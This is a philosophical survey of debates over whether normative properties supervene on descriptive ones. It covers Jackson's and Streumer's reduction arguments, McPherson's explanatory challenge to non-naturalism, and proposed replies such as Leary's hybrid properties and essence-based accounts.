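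This is a reasonable objection to treating supervenience as a conceptual truth, but it is weaker against the claim that supervenience is metaphysically necessary. We can copy something without knowing which of its features matter. Someone can photocopy a portrait without being able to say which lines make the face look sad, and the copy looks sad too. Similarly, we can suppose that Doris and her double face the same danger, feel the same fear, have the same thoughts and intentions, and act the same way with the same results. We may be unable to say what courage is without using words like "worthwhile" or "reckless", but it is very hard to believe that only one of them is brave.

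Roberts could reply that copying every line of a portrait guarantees the same expression, but copying everything else about a person doesn't guarantee the same courage if courage is partly sui generis. That is true, and it means that our concepts don't settle whether two people alike in every other respect could differ in courage. But it gives us no reason to think that they could.

### How much supervenience should we accept?

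Hattiangadi still accepts weak supervenience and a normative version of strong supervenience, on which any two worlds with the same descriptive facts *and the same basic moral principles* are morally alike. She can therefore explain why Hare's example seems so convincing. When we ask whether someone just like St Francis would have been good, we consider worlds as similar to ours as possible, and those worlds have our moral principles. Likewise, we would normally assume that those principles apply to Mara's double. So if metaphysical supervenience failed only in worlds with different principles, most of our judgements about examples would be the same.

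This weakens the argument from examples, but it doesn't meet Sidgwick's demand for an explanation of why these basic moral principles hold if they could have been different. Hattiangadi answers that many philosophers think the laws of nature could have been different, with no deeper explanation of why ours hold, and that this is no more of a problem for moral laws. But Sidgwick thought we can accept this about physics and not about right and wrong. Someone who agrees with him will find the comparison unconvincing, although Sidgwick gave little argument for treating the two differently.

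Bart Streumer defends the global thesis in *Standing up for supervenience* (2023). He argues that denying it has much more implausible consequences than denying key premises of the arguments against it does. This strategy is sensible, because we may compare our confidence in each claim. The arguments against supervenience rely on difficult assumptions about what ideal reflection would reveal and how conceivability relates to possibility. If these arguments succeed, there could be a world descriptively just like ours, with the same cyclist in the same pain, in which Mara has no duty to stop.

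Hattiangadi suggests that our normative concepts, or the essences of normative properties, may rule out worlds in which what Hitler did was permissible. It would then be enough for her argument that hard cases like the trolley problem could have had different moral answers. But she also says that we can conceive of a world like ours with no moral facts. If this shows that such a world is possible, then there is a possible world in which Hitler did everything he actually did and none of it was wrong. She would have to either accept this or explain why conceivability is a good guide to possibility in the trolley case but not here.

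For these reasons, strong supervenience on McPherson's base seems more likely to be true than not when both necessities are understood as metaphysical. It isn't a conceptual truth, so a non-naturalist can reject it without misunderstanding the word "ought". But if she does, she has to say that Mara's duty to stop depends partly on which moral principles our world happens to have.

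## Does supervenience show that normative properties are descriptive?

Suppose it would be wrong for Mara to walk past the cyclist. Strong supervenience implies that any possible act that matched hers descriptively would be wrong too. In 1998 Frank Jackson used this to argue that wrongness is a descriptive property. Campbell Brown and Bart Streumer have since defended their own versions of the argument, and Streumer applies it to every normative property.

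### From a list to a property

Suppose every possible act fits one of three complete descriptions. D1 describes Mara walking past the cyclist, D2 describes her stopping to help, and D3 describes a bank manager embezzling a client's savings. Each description also covers the rest of the world around the act, and none contains a normative word. Acts that fit D1 or D3 are wrong, and acts that fit D2 are not. By supervenience, no possible act fits D1 or D3 without being wrong. So in every possibility, the phrase "is D1 or D3" applies to all the wrong acts and no others.

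There are really infinitely many possible acts, but the reasoning is the same:

1. If an act is wrong, every possible act that fits the same complete description is wrong.
2. So if we join the complete descriptions of all possible wrong acts with "or", we get a predicate, D\*, that necessarily applies to all wrong acts and nothing else.
3. D\* is a descriptive predicate, since joining descriptions with "and" and "or" adds nothing normative.
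4. Predicates that necessarily apply to the same things ascribe the same property.
5. So "is wrong" and D\* ascribe the same property, and wrongness is a descriptive property.

The argument doesn't show which descriptive property wrongness is. Jackson meant his network of definitions to do that. He was also cautious about the fourth step. Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, quotes him as saying that necessary coincidence is a strong but not conclusive reason to identify two properties. Streumer accepts the step without this reservation.

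Someone who thinks the basic moral principles could have been different can reject the first step. Bader, in *The grounding argument against non-reductive moral realism*, compares this with fragility. Two glasses with the same structure might differ in fragility if the laws of nature were different, so fragility need not be identical to any feature of their structure. But Bader thinks non-naturalists shouldn't rely on this reply, since any difference in kind between normative and descriptive properties should depend on what those properties are, not on whether moral principles could vary.

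### Is every list a property?

The argument seems to assume that D\* ascribes a property, however long and miscellaneous it is. On a very generous view, there is exactly one property for every set of possible things. Schroeder (2018) objects in *Willing Belief* that we could not then use properties to say what things have in common. Take three acts: walking past, which is wrong, stopping, which is right, and embezzling, which is wrong. Exactly two sets of these acts contain both wrong ones, namely the set of those two and the set of all three. Exactly two also contain both walking past and stopping. If sharing a property were just belonging to the same set, the two wrong acts would have no more in common than a wrong act and a right one.

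Streumer doesn't need the generous view, because his opponents already believe that "is wrong" ascribes a property. D\* necessarily applies to the same acts, so he can say that D\* ascribes that property too. Schroeder points out that D\* may then ascribe a property *only* because "is wrong" does. Normative words would then have a special role in marking out real similarities, which is close to what some non-naturalists believe.

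Streumer's test also makes it too easy for a property to count as descriptive. It counts a property as descriptive if some descriptive predicate ascribes it, but the aliens' word "thgir" seemed to be descriptive and still referred to rightness. Schroeder shows that with predicates of this sort we could reach Streumer's conclusion without using supervenience. If someone was thinking about wrongness one morning, "has the property she was actually thinking about that morning" necessarily applies to exactly the wrong acts, so by the fourth step wrongness would be descriptive. This objection is serious because a non-naturalist can readily accept that wrongness has a descriptive name.

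### What do wrong acts have in common?

John McDowell doubted that we could always recognise a pattern in a list like D\*. However many cruel or dishonest acts we described in purely descriptive terms, we might be unable to see why they belonged together unless we already understood the moral word. If so, we couldn't use the descriptions alone to classify a new case. Philosophers often express this idea by calling the normative "shapeless" at the descriptive level.

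McDowell was criticising theories on which moral language expresses attitudes. His point does not refute Jackson, who accepted that D\* might be infinitely long and have no pattern we could recognise without moral words. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, compare reasons with tin openers. Physics has no notion of purpose, so physicists cannot group all possible tin openers together, but each tin opener is still a physical object. McNaughton and Rawling believe that normative facts are sui generis, but they don't think the lack of a pattern shows this.

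Stratton-Lake thinks the missing pattern matters for a different reason. A green circle and a red square both satisfy the predicate "is green or square", but the circle satisfies it only by being green and the square only by being square, and those properties are not alike. By contrast, all things that are scarlet, crimson or some other shade of red are similar in being red. Perhaps wrong acts are similar only in being wrong. If so, we could grant that "is wrong" and D\* ascribe the same property, but that property would be normative. The fact that two predicates ascribe the same property doesn't by itself show whether the property is normative or descriptive.

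This is a good reply to the step from one property to a *descriptive* property. Its weakness is that wrong acts might have some descriptive feature in common. Streumer argues from this possibility. If a simple utilitarian theory were true, "fails to produce the most happiness" would necessarily apply to exactly the wrong acts, and by the fourth step wrongness would be descriptive. But whether wrongness is descriptive surely depends on its nature, not on which moral theory is correct. So Streumer concludes that it is descriptive whichever theory is correct.

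Stratton-Lake replies that the truth of a claim about a property's nature can depend on which moral theories are true. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore held that to be right is to produce the best outcome. If a theory that permits us to do less good than we could is true, Moore was wrong about what rightness is. Streumer's principle also fits badly with the fourth step, in which we decide whether two properties are identical just by looking at which things have them. If we should look at their nature instead, we have a reason to reject that step.

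### Can different properties always go together?

Critics of the fourth step usually mention triangles. A closed figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles, but having three sides seems to be a different property from having three angles. Streumer asks where this will stop, since if these are two properties, having six half-sides and six half-angles may be a third. David Lewis thought that we sometimes count having three sides and having three angles as different properties and sometimes don't.

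Moberger (2019), in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, gives other examples, including one adapted from Parfit. Being an even prime number and being a positive square root of four necessarily belong to the number two and nothing else. Yet the first concerns which numbers divide it, and the second concerns what we get when we multiply it by itself. Streumer suspects that people who call these different properties are confusing properties with concepts. He could be right, since people can easily make the same mistake about water and H2O. But Moberger replies that Streumer needs independent evidence of confusion in these cases, and can't assume it whenever his principle gives an odd result.

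An example from ethics is harder to explain away. Suppose that, necessarily, God commands all and only the acts that produce the most happiness. By the fourth step, being commanded by God is the same property as producing the most happiness. A utilitarian and a believer in divine commands would then agree about what makes acts right and only describe it differently. Moberger thinks this is clearly false, and that naturalists too should therefore reject the fourth step. They could say that the two theories differ in how they represent the property that makes acts right. But suffering matters however we think about it, so it is hard to see how our ways of representing an act could help to make it right.

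McNaughton and Rawling's objection also concerns explanation. Suppose Anne has a reason to read to Betty because it would please them both. If having a reason to do something were the same property as its increasing happiness, Anne would have a reason because she has a reason. Nothing holds because of itself, so McNaughton and Rawling conclude that there must be two properties, even if they always go together. A defender of the identity can reply that we also say a liquid is water because it is H2O, although being water and being H2O are one property. That "because" may only mean that the second description tells us more. The reply is less convincing in Anne's case, since the pleasure seems to *give* her the reason.

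### Brown on redundant properties

Brown's argument doesn't start from the principle that properties are identical if they necessarily coincide. He thinks we should believe in only as many properties as we need to distinguish possibilities. To test a property, we imagine taking it away. If we could still distinguish every pair of worlds that we could distinguish before, the property was redundant. His argument, as Wielenberg (2011), in *The Failure of Brown's New Supervenience Argument*, sets it out, is:

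1. Ethical properties supervene on descriptive properties.
2. If they do, any ethical properties that are not descriptive are redundant.
3. No properties are redundant.
4. So all ethical properties are descriptive.

The second step follows from the definition. If two worlds differ in which acts are wrong, they also differ descriptively, so we could distinguish them without mentioning wrongness. Brown later limits the third step to *simple* properties, because complex ones add nothing to the world beyond their parts. For example, once we accept that things can be red and that they can be square, we add nothing by saying that some are both. Without this limit, the argument would also count against D\*, which distinguishes no worlds that its parts don't already distinguish.

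Wielenberg objects that the third step settles too many debates at once. Suppose a God who believes all truths and no falsehoods exists in every possible world. Being true and being believed by God would then necessarily coincide, so both properties would be redundant. He says we should not be able to refute the existence of such a God so quickly. He says the same about refuting the view that conscious experiences have nonphysical properties that supervene on physical ones.

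In *Still No Redundant Properties*, Brown (2012) replies that his principle doesn't rule out God. Perhaps being true and being believed by God are one property, in which case we couldn't distinguish some worlds without it. Or perhaps only one of the two phrases ascribes a property. Some philosophers think that truth is not a property, and they don't conclude that nothing is true. This answers the argument about God, but Brown admits that any premise strong enough to establish naturalism is bound to be controversial.

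Wielenberg's more important objection is that people have other grounds for believing in irreducible ethical properties. Some say that we can just see that certain events are good or bad, and Enoch argues that we need such properties to deliberate. Brown grants that we have some reason to believe in these properties because some events seem to have them, but he thinks this reason is outweighed. Some people feel the presence of dead relatives, and we can explain their feelings without believing in ghosts. The comparison works fairly well against appeals to how things seem, but it doesn't answer Enoch, who claims that we need normative truths for deliberation rather than explanation. If his argument succeeded, we would be justified in believing in irreducible properties even though they distinguish no possibilities. So Brown gives us a reason to do without these properties if we can, but his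 argument can't show that we can.

### Bader's grounding argument

A non-naturalist could accept the examples about numbers and triangles and say that wrongness is another property that always accompanies a different one. Bader thinks the non-naturalist must also explain what makes these two properties rather than two ways of thinking about one. Being red and square, for example, is surely the same property as being square and red, and a theory that distinguished them would only reflect a difference in wording.

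Bader first suggests that properties are identical when they have the same grounds. This lets us distinguish being three-angled from being three-sided, because a figure has the first property in virtue of its angles and the second in virtue of its sides. But it makes it harder to distinguish wrongness from a descriptive property. Suppose walking past is wrong because the cyclist is hurt and Mara could easily help her, and embezzling is wrong because the manager secretly took his client's savings. We can make a descriptive property by joining these grounds with "or", so that an act has the property if it either leaves an injured person whom one could easily help or secretly takes a client's savings. Mara's act has this property because she leaves the cyclist, and the manager's act has it because he takes the money. These are the same facts that make their acts wrong. If we do this for every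 possible wrong act, we get a descriptive property with the same grounds as wrongness, so by Bader's test the two are identical.

Non-naturalists who think that normative laws help to ground particular facts can say that the grounds differ, since no such law helps to ground the descriptive property. Bader replies that this confuses what grounds a fact with what connects the fact to its grounds. A normative law connects an injury to an obligation without being one of the obligation's grounds, just as a rule of inference connects premises to a conclusion without being a further premise.

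Moberger questions the test itself. The number two seems to be an even prime and a positive square root of four in virtue of its own nature, so these properties apparently have the same grounds, yet they still seem different. Bader himself describes a further limit. Kant held that happiness is good only if the happy person has a good will. On this view, her happiness makes her situation good, and her good will enables it to do so. But the property of being happy and having a good will is grounded in both parts in the same way, and neither is merely a condition. So the argument does not work for normative properties that depend on enabling conditions, unless we can find a descriptive property that has the same conditions. If Dancy is right about how often facts need enablers, this could exempt a great many normative properties, though not necessarily all.

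To protect the rest, Bader distinguishes two kinds of grounding. The cyclist's injury *metaphysically* grounds the descriptive property, the way being red makes something red or square, but it *normatively* grounds the wrongness of walking past. The properties are different because the same facts give rise to them in different ways. This would explain why they always go together and why only one is normative. However, Stratton-Lake notes that Jackson could deny that there is more than one kind of grounding. Bader concludes only that if irreducible normative properties exist, there must be an irreducibly normative way of grounding them, and he expects some people to take this as another reason to think they don't exist.

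### Streumer's reversal

Streumer thinks that normative properties would have to be descriptive, but he is not a naturalist. *Are normative properties descriptive properties?* (Streumer 2011) argues that if they were descriptive, it would be possible to say which descriptive properties they are, and that this is impossible. In *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), he asks what could make a normative word ascribe one descriptive property rather than another. He rejects the answer that it is how people would use the word in certain conditions, whether specified in descriptive or normative terms, and the answer that it is the true moral theory.

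If there were any normative properties, then, they would be both descriptive and not descriptive. Streumer concludes that there can't be any. He also rejects expressivism, so he thinks that when Mara judges that she ought to stop, she ascribes a property that doesn't exist, and her judgement is false. The same goes for judgements about reasons for belief, so on his view there is no reason to believe anything, including his own theory.

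An argument of this form fails if one of its parts fails or if it leaves out an alternative. Schroeder thinks Streumer's list of ways a word could come to ascribe a property is far too short. Boyd's causal theory, for example, does not seem to be on it. If Streumer is right that normative properties are not descriptive but wrong that they would have to be, we are left with non-naturalism, which Stratton-Lake would welcome.

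The fourth step of Jackson's argument also limits what kind of error theorist Streumer can be. If rightness and wrongness are properties that nothing could possibly have, as some error theorists think, then "is right", "is wrong" and "is a round square" necessarily apply to the same things, namely nothing, and by the fourth step they all ascribe the same property. As Moberger points out, only an error theorist who says that there are no normative properties at all can accept the step. Streumer can say this, but error theorists who think that there are such properties can't use the step.

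Streumer accepts that nobody can believe his theory. He holds that a person can't believe something while thinking there is no reason to believe it, unless the belief is compulsive or deluded. Anyone who believed and fully understood the theory would think there was no reason to believe it, and so could not believe it after all. Streumer says he doesn't fully believe it himself. He regards the impossibility of believing it as an advantage, since it would explain why the theory seems so implausible even if it is true.

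Stratton-Lake thinks that we can believe the theory. He also suggests a simpler way to resist it: comparing our confidence in the fourth step with our confidence that, say, rape is wrong. If we can't keep both, we should give up the controversial principle about properties. Streumer could answer that we are confident that rape is wrong only because we can't believe the alternative. But this doesn't explain our confidence about morality in particular. People can believe that nothing is morally wrong while still thinking that there are reasons for belief, as some moral error theorists do. Most of us could believe that too, yet we are much surer that rape is wrong than that necessarily coinciding predicates always ascribe a single property.

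## If normative facts are sui generis, why can they not vary freely?

Even if two different properties can always go together, we may still want to know why they do. It is easy to see why every three-sided figure has three angles, because the sides form the angles. But non-naturalists think that the wrongness of walking past the cyclist is quite unlike her bleeding, Mara's ability to help, or any other descriptive feature of the case. If so, it is much harder to see why any possible act that matched Mara's in every descriptive respect would have to be wrong too.

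### McPherson's argument

McPherson developed this puzzle into an argument against non-naturalism in 2012. He calls two properties discontinuous if they are different, neither reduces to the other, and they aren't of the same general kind. Scarlet and red are different properties but not discontinuous, since being scarlet is a way of being red. If we include a step that McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Supervenience of the Normative and the Autonomy of Essence*, later spelled out, the argument is:

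1. As a matter of metaphysical necessity, things can't differ in their normative properties without differing in their base properties.
2. If properties are discontinuous, we should expect every combination of them to be possible, unless something explains why not.
3. Non-naturalists think normative properties are discontinuous with base properties, and they have no explanation of why some combinations are impossible.
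4. So non-naturalists must accept a necessary connection that nothing explains.
5. Accepting an unexplained necessary connection between discontinuous properties counts significantly against a theory.
6. So supervenience counts significantly against non-naturalism.

Being red and being square illustrate the second step. There are red squares, red things that aren't square, squares that aren't red, and things that are neither. If someone told you that every square thing in every possible world was red, you would want to know why no square could be another color.

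Naturalists can readily explain supervenience. If wrongness is identical to some descriptive property, two acts that match in every descriptive respect also match in wrongness, because wrongness is one of those respects. If wrongness is instead a further property with a descriptive essence, any act that fits the description is therefore wrong.

Non-naturalists reject both answers. McPherson admits that this doesn't prove they can have no other answer, and he rests much of his case on the failure of the alternatives. For example, Russ Shafer-Landau once suggested that certain non-moral properties "must give rise to" a moral property. McPherson replies that this suggestion only states the connection we wanted to explain.

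The conclusion is modest. McPherson thinks non-naturalism is coherent and has real attractions, and he allows that these might outweigh the cost.

### Hume's dictum

Philosophers use the name "Hume's dictum" for a stronger principle, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. Together with supervenience, it would refute non-naturalism outright. McPherson doesn't rely on it, partly because it seems to have counterexamples. For example, scarlet and red are different properties, but whatever is scarlet must be red. He also doubts that our intuitions about what is possible are reliable enough to rule out a theory regardless of its other merits.

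Gordon (2023), in *Resurrecting the Hume's Dictum argument against metaethical non-naturalism*, thinks that critics of non-naturalism gave up the dictum too quickly. On McPherson's principle, a good explanation of the necessary connection between normative and descriptive facts removes the problem. Non-naturalists can therefore keep devising new explanations, each of which their critics then have to refute. Gordon proposes two narrower versions of the dictum, on which the connection would be a problem even if it were explained.

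One version draws on the philosopher David Armstrong's idea that the possible worlds are all the ways of arranging fundamental properties. Suppose there are two objects and two fundamental properties. Each object either has or lacks each property, so there are sixteen arrangements, all possible on this view. It follows that any pattern of fundamental properties could occur without any *other* fundamental properties. If some normative properties are fundamental, the view therefore allows a world that supervenience rules out, one with the same fundamental physical facts as ours, and the same injured cyclist, in which nothing is good or bad, right or wrong.

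Armstrong's idea gives a simple account of what is possible, but a non-naturalist who accepts supervenience has a reason to restrict it. She can point out that it may need restricting anyway, because nothing can have a mass of both exactly one gram and exactly two grams. If exact masses are fundamental properties, some arrangements of fundamental properties are therefore impossible.

Gordon's other version rests on the claim that any pattern of properties we can conceive of could occur without any properties discontinuous with those in it. He supports this with zombies, creatures physically just like us but with no conscious experience. Dualists, who think the mind is different in kind from anything physical, may disagree about whether zombies are possible, but Gordon knows of no dualist who denies that they are conceivable. If badness is just as different from the physical and psychological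 facts, we should be able to conceive of a world with all our pain and no badness.

Many non-naturalists say they can't conceive of a world that matches ours descriptively but differs normatively. Gordon asks what could prevent them. Presumably only the natures of the things involved could make such a world inconceivable. But the nature of pain, as people usually understand it, doesn't include badness, and non-naturalists deny that the essence of badness includes any descriptive condition sufficient for being bad. This is a good challenge, though it depends on a general link between conceivability and possibility that many philosophers reject. A non-naturalist might also answer that some descriptive-seeming properties, such as being in pain, have normative consequences by their nature.

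### Leary's hybrid properties

Leary proposed an answer of this kind in 2017. She thinks that some normative properties are sui generis but that others, which she calls hybrid, connect them with the descriptive facts. One of her examples is promising. Suppose Mara freely told her friend that she would come at noon, and the friend took her at her word. Leary suggests that two things could be part of what it is to be a promise:

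1. If facts like these obtain, Mara has promised to come.
2. If Mara has promised to come, she has a reason to come.

The descriptive facts ground the promise, and the promise grounds the reason. Since grounding passes along such a chain, the descriptive facts ground the reason too. Mara's double said the same thing to the same sort of friend, so she too has made a promise and has a reason to keep it. Promising is a hybrid property, a kind Leary compares to "double-sided tape". If every normative fact depends on a hybrid in this way, cases that match descriptively can't differ normatively. Being a reason can still be sui generis, because the connection comes from the essence of promising rather than the essence of being a reason.

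Why does promising have this essence rather than another? Leary answers that this is the wrong sort of question, drawing on Shamik Dasgupta's view that facts about essence are "autonomous", meaning that they neither have nor need an explanation. It makes sense to ask what caused the Big Bang, even if it had no cause, but not to ask what *caused* two and two to make four. Similarly, once we know that smiling just is having one's face arranged in a certain way, it seems confused to ask why it isn't something else.

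### Are there any hybrid properties?

In *Essentially grounded non-naturalism and normative supervenience*, Toppinen (2017) argues that nothing is hybrid in Leary's sense. A consequentialist might think Mara has a reason to keep her promise only if keeping it would do some good, but still know how people make promises, what others then expect, and why the practice would collapse if hardly anyone kept their word. The consequentialist may be wrong about Mara's reasons, but doesn't seem to be missing anything about what a promise *is*. If she isn't, then giving people reasons isn't part of the essence of promising.

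Other properties seem to have the opposite problem, since their connection with wrongness looks secure but their connection with descriptive facts doesn't. Plausibly, it is part of the essence of retributive injustice that a retributively unjust punishment is wrong. But someone might deny that punishing an innocent man is retributively unjust, because he thinks that nobody has the kind of free will that retributive justice and injustice require. He may be mistaken, but he seems to know what retributive injustice is.

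Leary could reply that people often understand a word without knowing the essence of what it stands for, as they did with "water". Toppinen answers that anyone who understands "water" can see that it stands for some kind of stuff, whose composition we might have to discover. Nothing about promises suggests a hidden composition. His argument is persuasive about promises but less so about pain. There he relies on the intuition that people who think it is good when the wicked suffer could know everything about what pain is, and he accepts that not everyone will share it.

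Even if pain is a hybrid property, Leary needs many other hybrid properties. The essence of pain might explain why two matching pains are equally bad, but not why two matching promises are equally binding. Toppinen points out that Leary's hybrids together have to account for every possible way of having a sui generis normative property.

Even if there are enough of them, Faraci (2017) argues in *Hybrid Non-Naturalism Does Not Meet the Supervenience Challenge* that they explain only half of supervenience. They explain why certain descriptive facts are enough to give Mara a reason, but not why she couldn't have a reason without any such facts. Mara and her double might have made the same promise and met the same cyclist, while only the double has an extra reason to walk on, one that nothing gives her. The two would then be the same descriptively but differ normatively.

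Leary thinks that facts about essences settle what is possible, so if no property's essence allows for such a reason, nothing more needs explaining. Faraci replies with an example. No prime number greater than two is even, because every even number greater than two is divisible by two as well as by itself and one. This is a better explanation than going through the primes and noting that those greater than two are all odd. We can therefore explain why nothing has a certain combination of features without explaining why any property has the essence it has. We should expect a similar explanation of why no reason lacks a descriptive ground, and it is hard to see where non-naturalists could find one. Faraci adds that people are often surer of supervenience than of which particular things are good or bad, so their confidence doesn't seem to come from knowing which hybrids there are.

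This objection is especially serious because it would still apply if Leary were right about promises, pain and all her other examples.

McPherson and Plunkett object that Leary has moved the puzzling necessity into the essence of the hybrid. In 2012 McPherson had already given the name "bruteness revenge" to explanations that remove one unexplained necessity by relying on another. Leary's proposal seems to avoid this, since she doesn't think that facts about essence can have explanations. McPherson and Plunkett therefore revise the principle. On their version, it counts against a theory to posit *any* unexplained fact that prevents discontinuous properties from combining freely, even if the fact is about an essence.

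They defend the revision with the example of George, who hates broccoli. Someone might explain this by saying that hating broccoli is part of George's essence. If an infallible oracle told us so, perhaps we should accept that nothing was left to explain. Without the oracle, we have no good reason to believe it, because we have no reason to think that people's tastes in vegetables belong to their essences. Similarly, hybrid properties would explain supervenience if they existed, but that alone doesn't make it reasonable to believe in them.

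Familiar claims about essence are easier to believe because they show how things of the same general kind fit together. If we learn that water molecules consist of hydrogen and oxygen, we can see why water is nothing over and above those ingredients. But a hybrid's essence would have to connect things that non-naturalists think are radically unlike. Exactly the right hybrids would also have to exist. If some were missing, Leary couldn't explain some normative facts, and if there were too many, some might give rise to properties that conflicted with the normative ones.

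Leary replies that we find out which hybrids exist by doing ethics. If careful thought about promises convinces us that they always give people reasons, we have evidence about promising. McPherson and Plunkett doubt that this is enough, because a moral argument might show that promises give reasons without showing that this is part of their essence. They report that Leary mainly aimed to show that a non-naturalist explanation is possible, and they agree that she succeeded. But a possible explanation doesn't remove the difficulty unless we have some reason to think it is true.

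Someone who is certain that agony is bad by its nature may think she has such a reason. But a naturalist could share her certainty and explain it by saying that badness is partly a matter of how experiences feel. As McPherson and Plunkett point out, an essential connection between two properties is some evidence that they are not so different.

### Conceptual truths

Other non-naturalists try to explain supervenience through our concepts. Rocheleau-Houle (2018), in *Non-Naturalism and the Metaphysics of Normative Properties*, discusses Enoch's version, which distinguishes the general claim that normative properties supervene on some base properties from specific claims about which base properties bring which normative ones. Enoch takes the general claim to be a basic conceptual truth.

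Väyrynen credits Jamie Dreier with the objection that this doesn't explain the necessity that needs explaining. Perhaps our concepts explain why every wrong act must have *some* base property that necessitates its wrongness, but we still don't know why the particular features of Mara's act, such as leaving an injured woman to bleed, necessitate its wrongness. Enoch explains such connections by appealing to basic normative laws, though whether these laws can explain anything is a large, separate question.

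Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) go further and think that some of the specific connections are conceptual truths too, which they call "moral fixed points". One example is that it is wrong, at least other things equal, to kill people for fun. If someone denied this, we might well wonder whether she understood the word "wrong". But supervenience also applies to hard cases, such as a lie told out of kindness, and people who disagree about those all seem to understand the word. So even if there are fixed points, they probably cover only a small part of the connections we want to explain.

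A deeper problem is that showing a claim to be a conceptual truth doesn't explain why it is true. Väyrynen gives the example of the claim that magnets attract iron. Even if this were part of our concept of a magnet, so that nobody who denied it fully understood the word, we would still need physics to explain how magnets attract iron. People who don't think the claim is a conceptual truth can accept the same explanation.

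McPherson makes a similar point with an invented word. Suppose I say that "kats" refers to cats and that, by definition, all kats wear hats. My attempt to define the word fails, because saying this doesn't make any cat wear a hat. A definition can't create a connection between things that already exist. When a conceptual truth does connect two properties, something about the properties must ensure that the connection holds. Bachelors must be unmarried, for example, because being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. Non-naturalists can't explain the connection between pain and badness this way without giving up the claim that badness is sui generis.

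Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that people don't invent the concept of wrongness the way I invented "kat", and that a good concept reflects the nature of the property it is about. But then the nature of wrongness, rather than our concept of it, explains why killing people for fun is wrong.

### The essence of wrongness

In *The Moral Universe* (2024), Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau base their account of morality on essence. Such an account can avoid the objection about magnets because it traces moral truths to what moral properties are. For instance, one could say that it is part of the essence of *wrongness* that killing people for fun is wrong, just as it is part of the essence of acids that they donate protons.

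Putting the connection in the essence of wrongness, rather than in a hybrid such as promising, could also help with Faraci's objection. If the essence of wrongness included a complete list of the features that can make an act wrong, no act could be wrong without one of them. That would explain why descriptive facts are both necessary and sufficient for wrongness.

The more the essence includes, though, the harder it is to say that wrongness is sui generis. Leary introduced hybrids because her definition of non-naturalism rules out essences that include non-normative sufficient conditions. Gordon likewise says that if every normative property had such an essence, the result would be a paradigm of naturalism or supernaturalism. A defender can reply that Leary's definition is too strict. Perhaps wrongness could have an essence that mentions killing and still be unlike anything scientists study.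 On McPherson and Plunkett's account, after all, the important question is how similar the properties are.

McPherson considered a simple version of the essence-based strategy in 2012. On this version, to be a reason is to play a certain justifying role and to have a certain base property, such as promoting happiness. This would explain why reasons have that base property. But when a definition has several parts, those parts can usually occur separately. A bachelor is an adult, unmarried male, for example, but many adult males are married. On the proposed definition of a reason, the justifying role could combine with promoting happiness but not with promoting misery, and we would still need to explain why it can combine with one and not the other.

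A non-naturalist can answer that being a reason doesn't have parts the way being a bachelor does, so there is no separate role for us to combine with anything else. This is a fair reply to McPherson's example, but it doesn't answer the revised principle, since we can still ask why we should believe that a property unlike any descriptive property has descriptive conditions in its essence.

### Do mathematics and the mind have similar necessities?

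Everyone has to stop explaining somewhere, and Shafer-Landau points out that physicists have no deeper explanation of their most fundamental laws. McPherson replies that accepting unexplained things is different from accepting unexplained *necessary connections* between things of different kinds. Physicists may have to accept unexplained laws, but most philosophers think those laws could have been different, and so are not necessary connections.

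Mathematics is a better comparison. Platonists think that numbers are abstract objects that exist necessarily and don't reduce to anything else. McPherson says that even if Platonism requires unexplained necessities and is still the best philosophy of mathematics, this would show only that the great success of mathematics can outweigh that drawback. Moral philosophers can't claim comparable success. Many mathematical necessities also connect numbers with other numbers, while a non-naturalist has to connect descriptive properties, such as bleeding, with wrongness.

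Some non-naturalists hold a view that Gordon calls Moral Platonism, according to which sui generis normative properties can belong to *kinds* of act instead of particular acts. Leaving an injured person to bleed would be a wrong kind of act in every possible world, whether or not anyone ever did it, just as two is prime in every possible world. Mara's act would presumably be wrong because it belongs to that kind, and any matching act would belong to it too.

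Gordon concedes that Moral Platonism avoids his principle about discontinuous properties, because he has to make an exception for properties that something has in every possible world, such as being identical to itself. But the view doesn't avoid his principle about fundamental properties, and we can still ask why this kind of act has to be wrong. A Moral Platonist will probably say that being wrong is part of the kind's essence, which brings back McPherson and Plunkett's objection.

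One property can necessitate another without being identical to it, and the philosophy of mind has a model of how. McPherson's example is a Coke machine. If a machine reliably gives you a Coke when you put in money, it is a Coke machine, whether it is made of steel or mud brick. So being a Coke machine isn't the same property as any one physical arrangement. But it is no mystery why a particular arrangement of steel and plastic makes something a Coke machine. The arrangement guarantees that a Coke comes out when you put money in. Many philosophers think that mental states depend on the brain in a similar way.

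This explanation works because what makes something a Coke machine is what it causes, and the physical facts settle that. Nobody feels that Coke machines are just too different from steel and plastic, but non-naturalists do feel that wrongness is just too different from descriptive facts. They also deny that being wrong is a matter of having certain causes and effects, so the explanation doesn't help them.

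Conscious experience seems a closer comparison, but it gives little support to anyone who wants both a difference in kind and a metaphysically necessary connection. Dualists think experience is different in kind from anything physical, and they usually conclude that the physical facts don't necessitate it. They think there could have been zombies, and that in our world laws of nature connect brains with experiences. The corresponding view in ethics is Hattiangadi's, on which the basic moral principles could have been different.

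### Can non-naturalists accept the cost?

Rocheleau-Houle examines Leary's proposal, the two appeals to conceptual truths and several other explanations, and finds none of them convincing. But a non-naturalist doesn't have to find an explanation. McPherson credits Enoch with a simpler reply, which is to accept that the unexplained connection counts against non-naturalism but deny that it counts very heavily. This reply is consistent with every step of McPherson's argument, since he claims only that the connection counts significantly against the view.

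McPherson thinks the reply is misguided but admits that it is hard to argue about how much an unexplained necessity should count against a view. He suggests considering the same move elsewhere. Someone who couldn't explain how the mind depends on the brain could just say that it *must*, and so could anyone with a similar puzzle. Most of us would think they had given up too easily. McPherson conjectures that a person untroubled by all these cases would end up with unexplained necessities almost everywhere. She could still be a non-naturalist about ethics, but she would no longer think ethics was special in this respect.

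Enoch doesn't have to go that far. He can say that we should accept an unexplained necessity only when we have strong reason to believe in the things it connects, and that our need to deliberate gives us such a reason in ethics. This policy is sensible, but it makes his reply depend on his argument about deliberation, including the doubtful claim that nothing descriptive could be what we look for when we deliberate.

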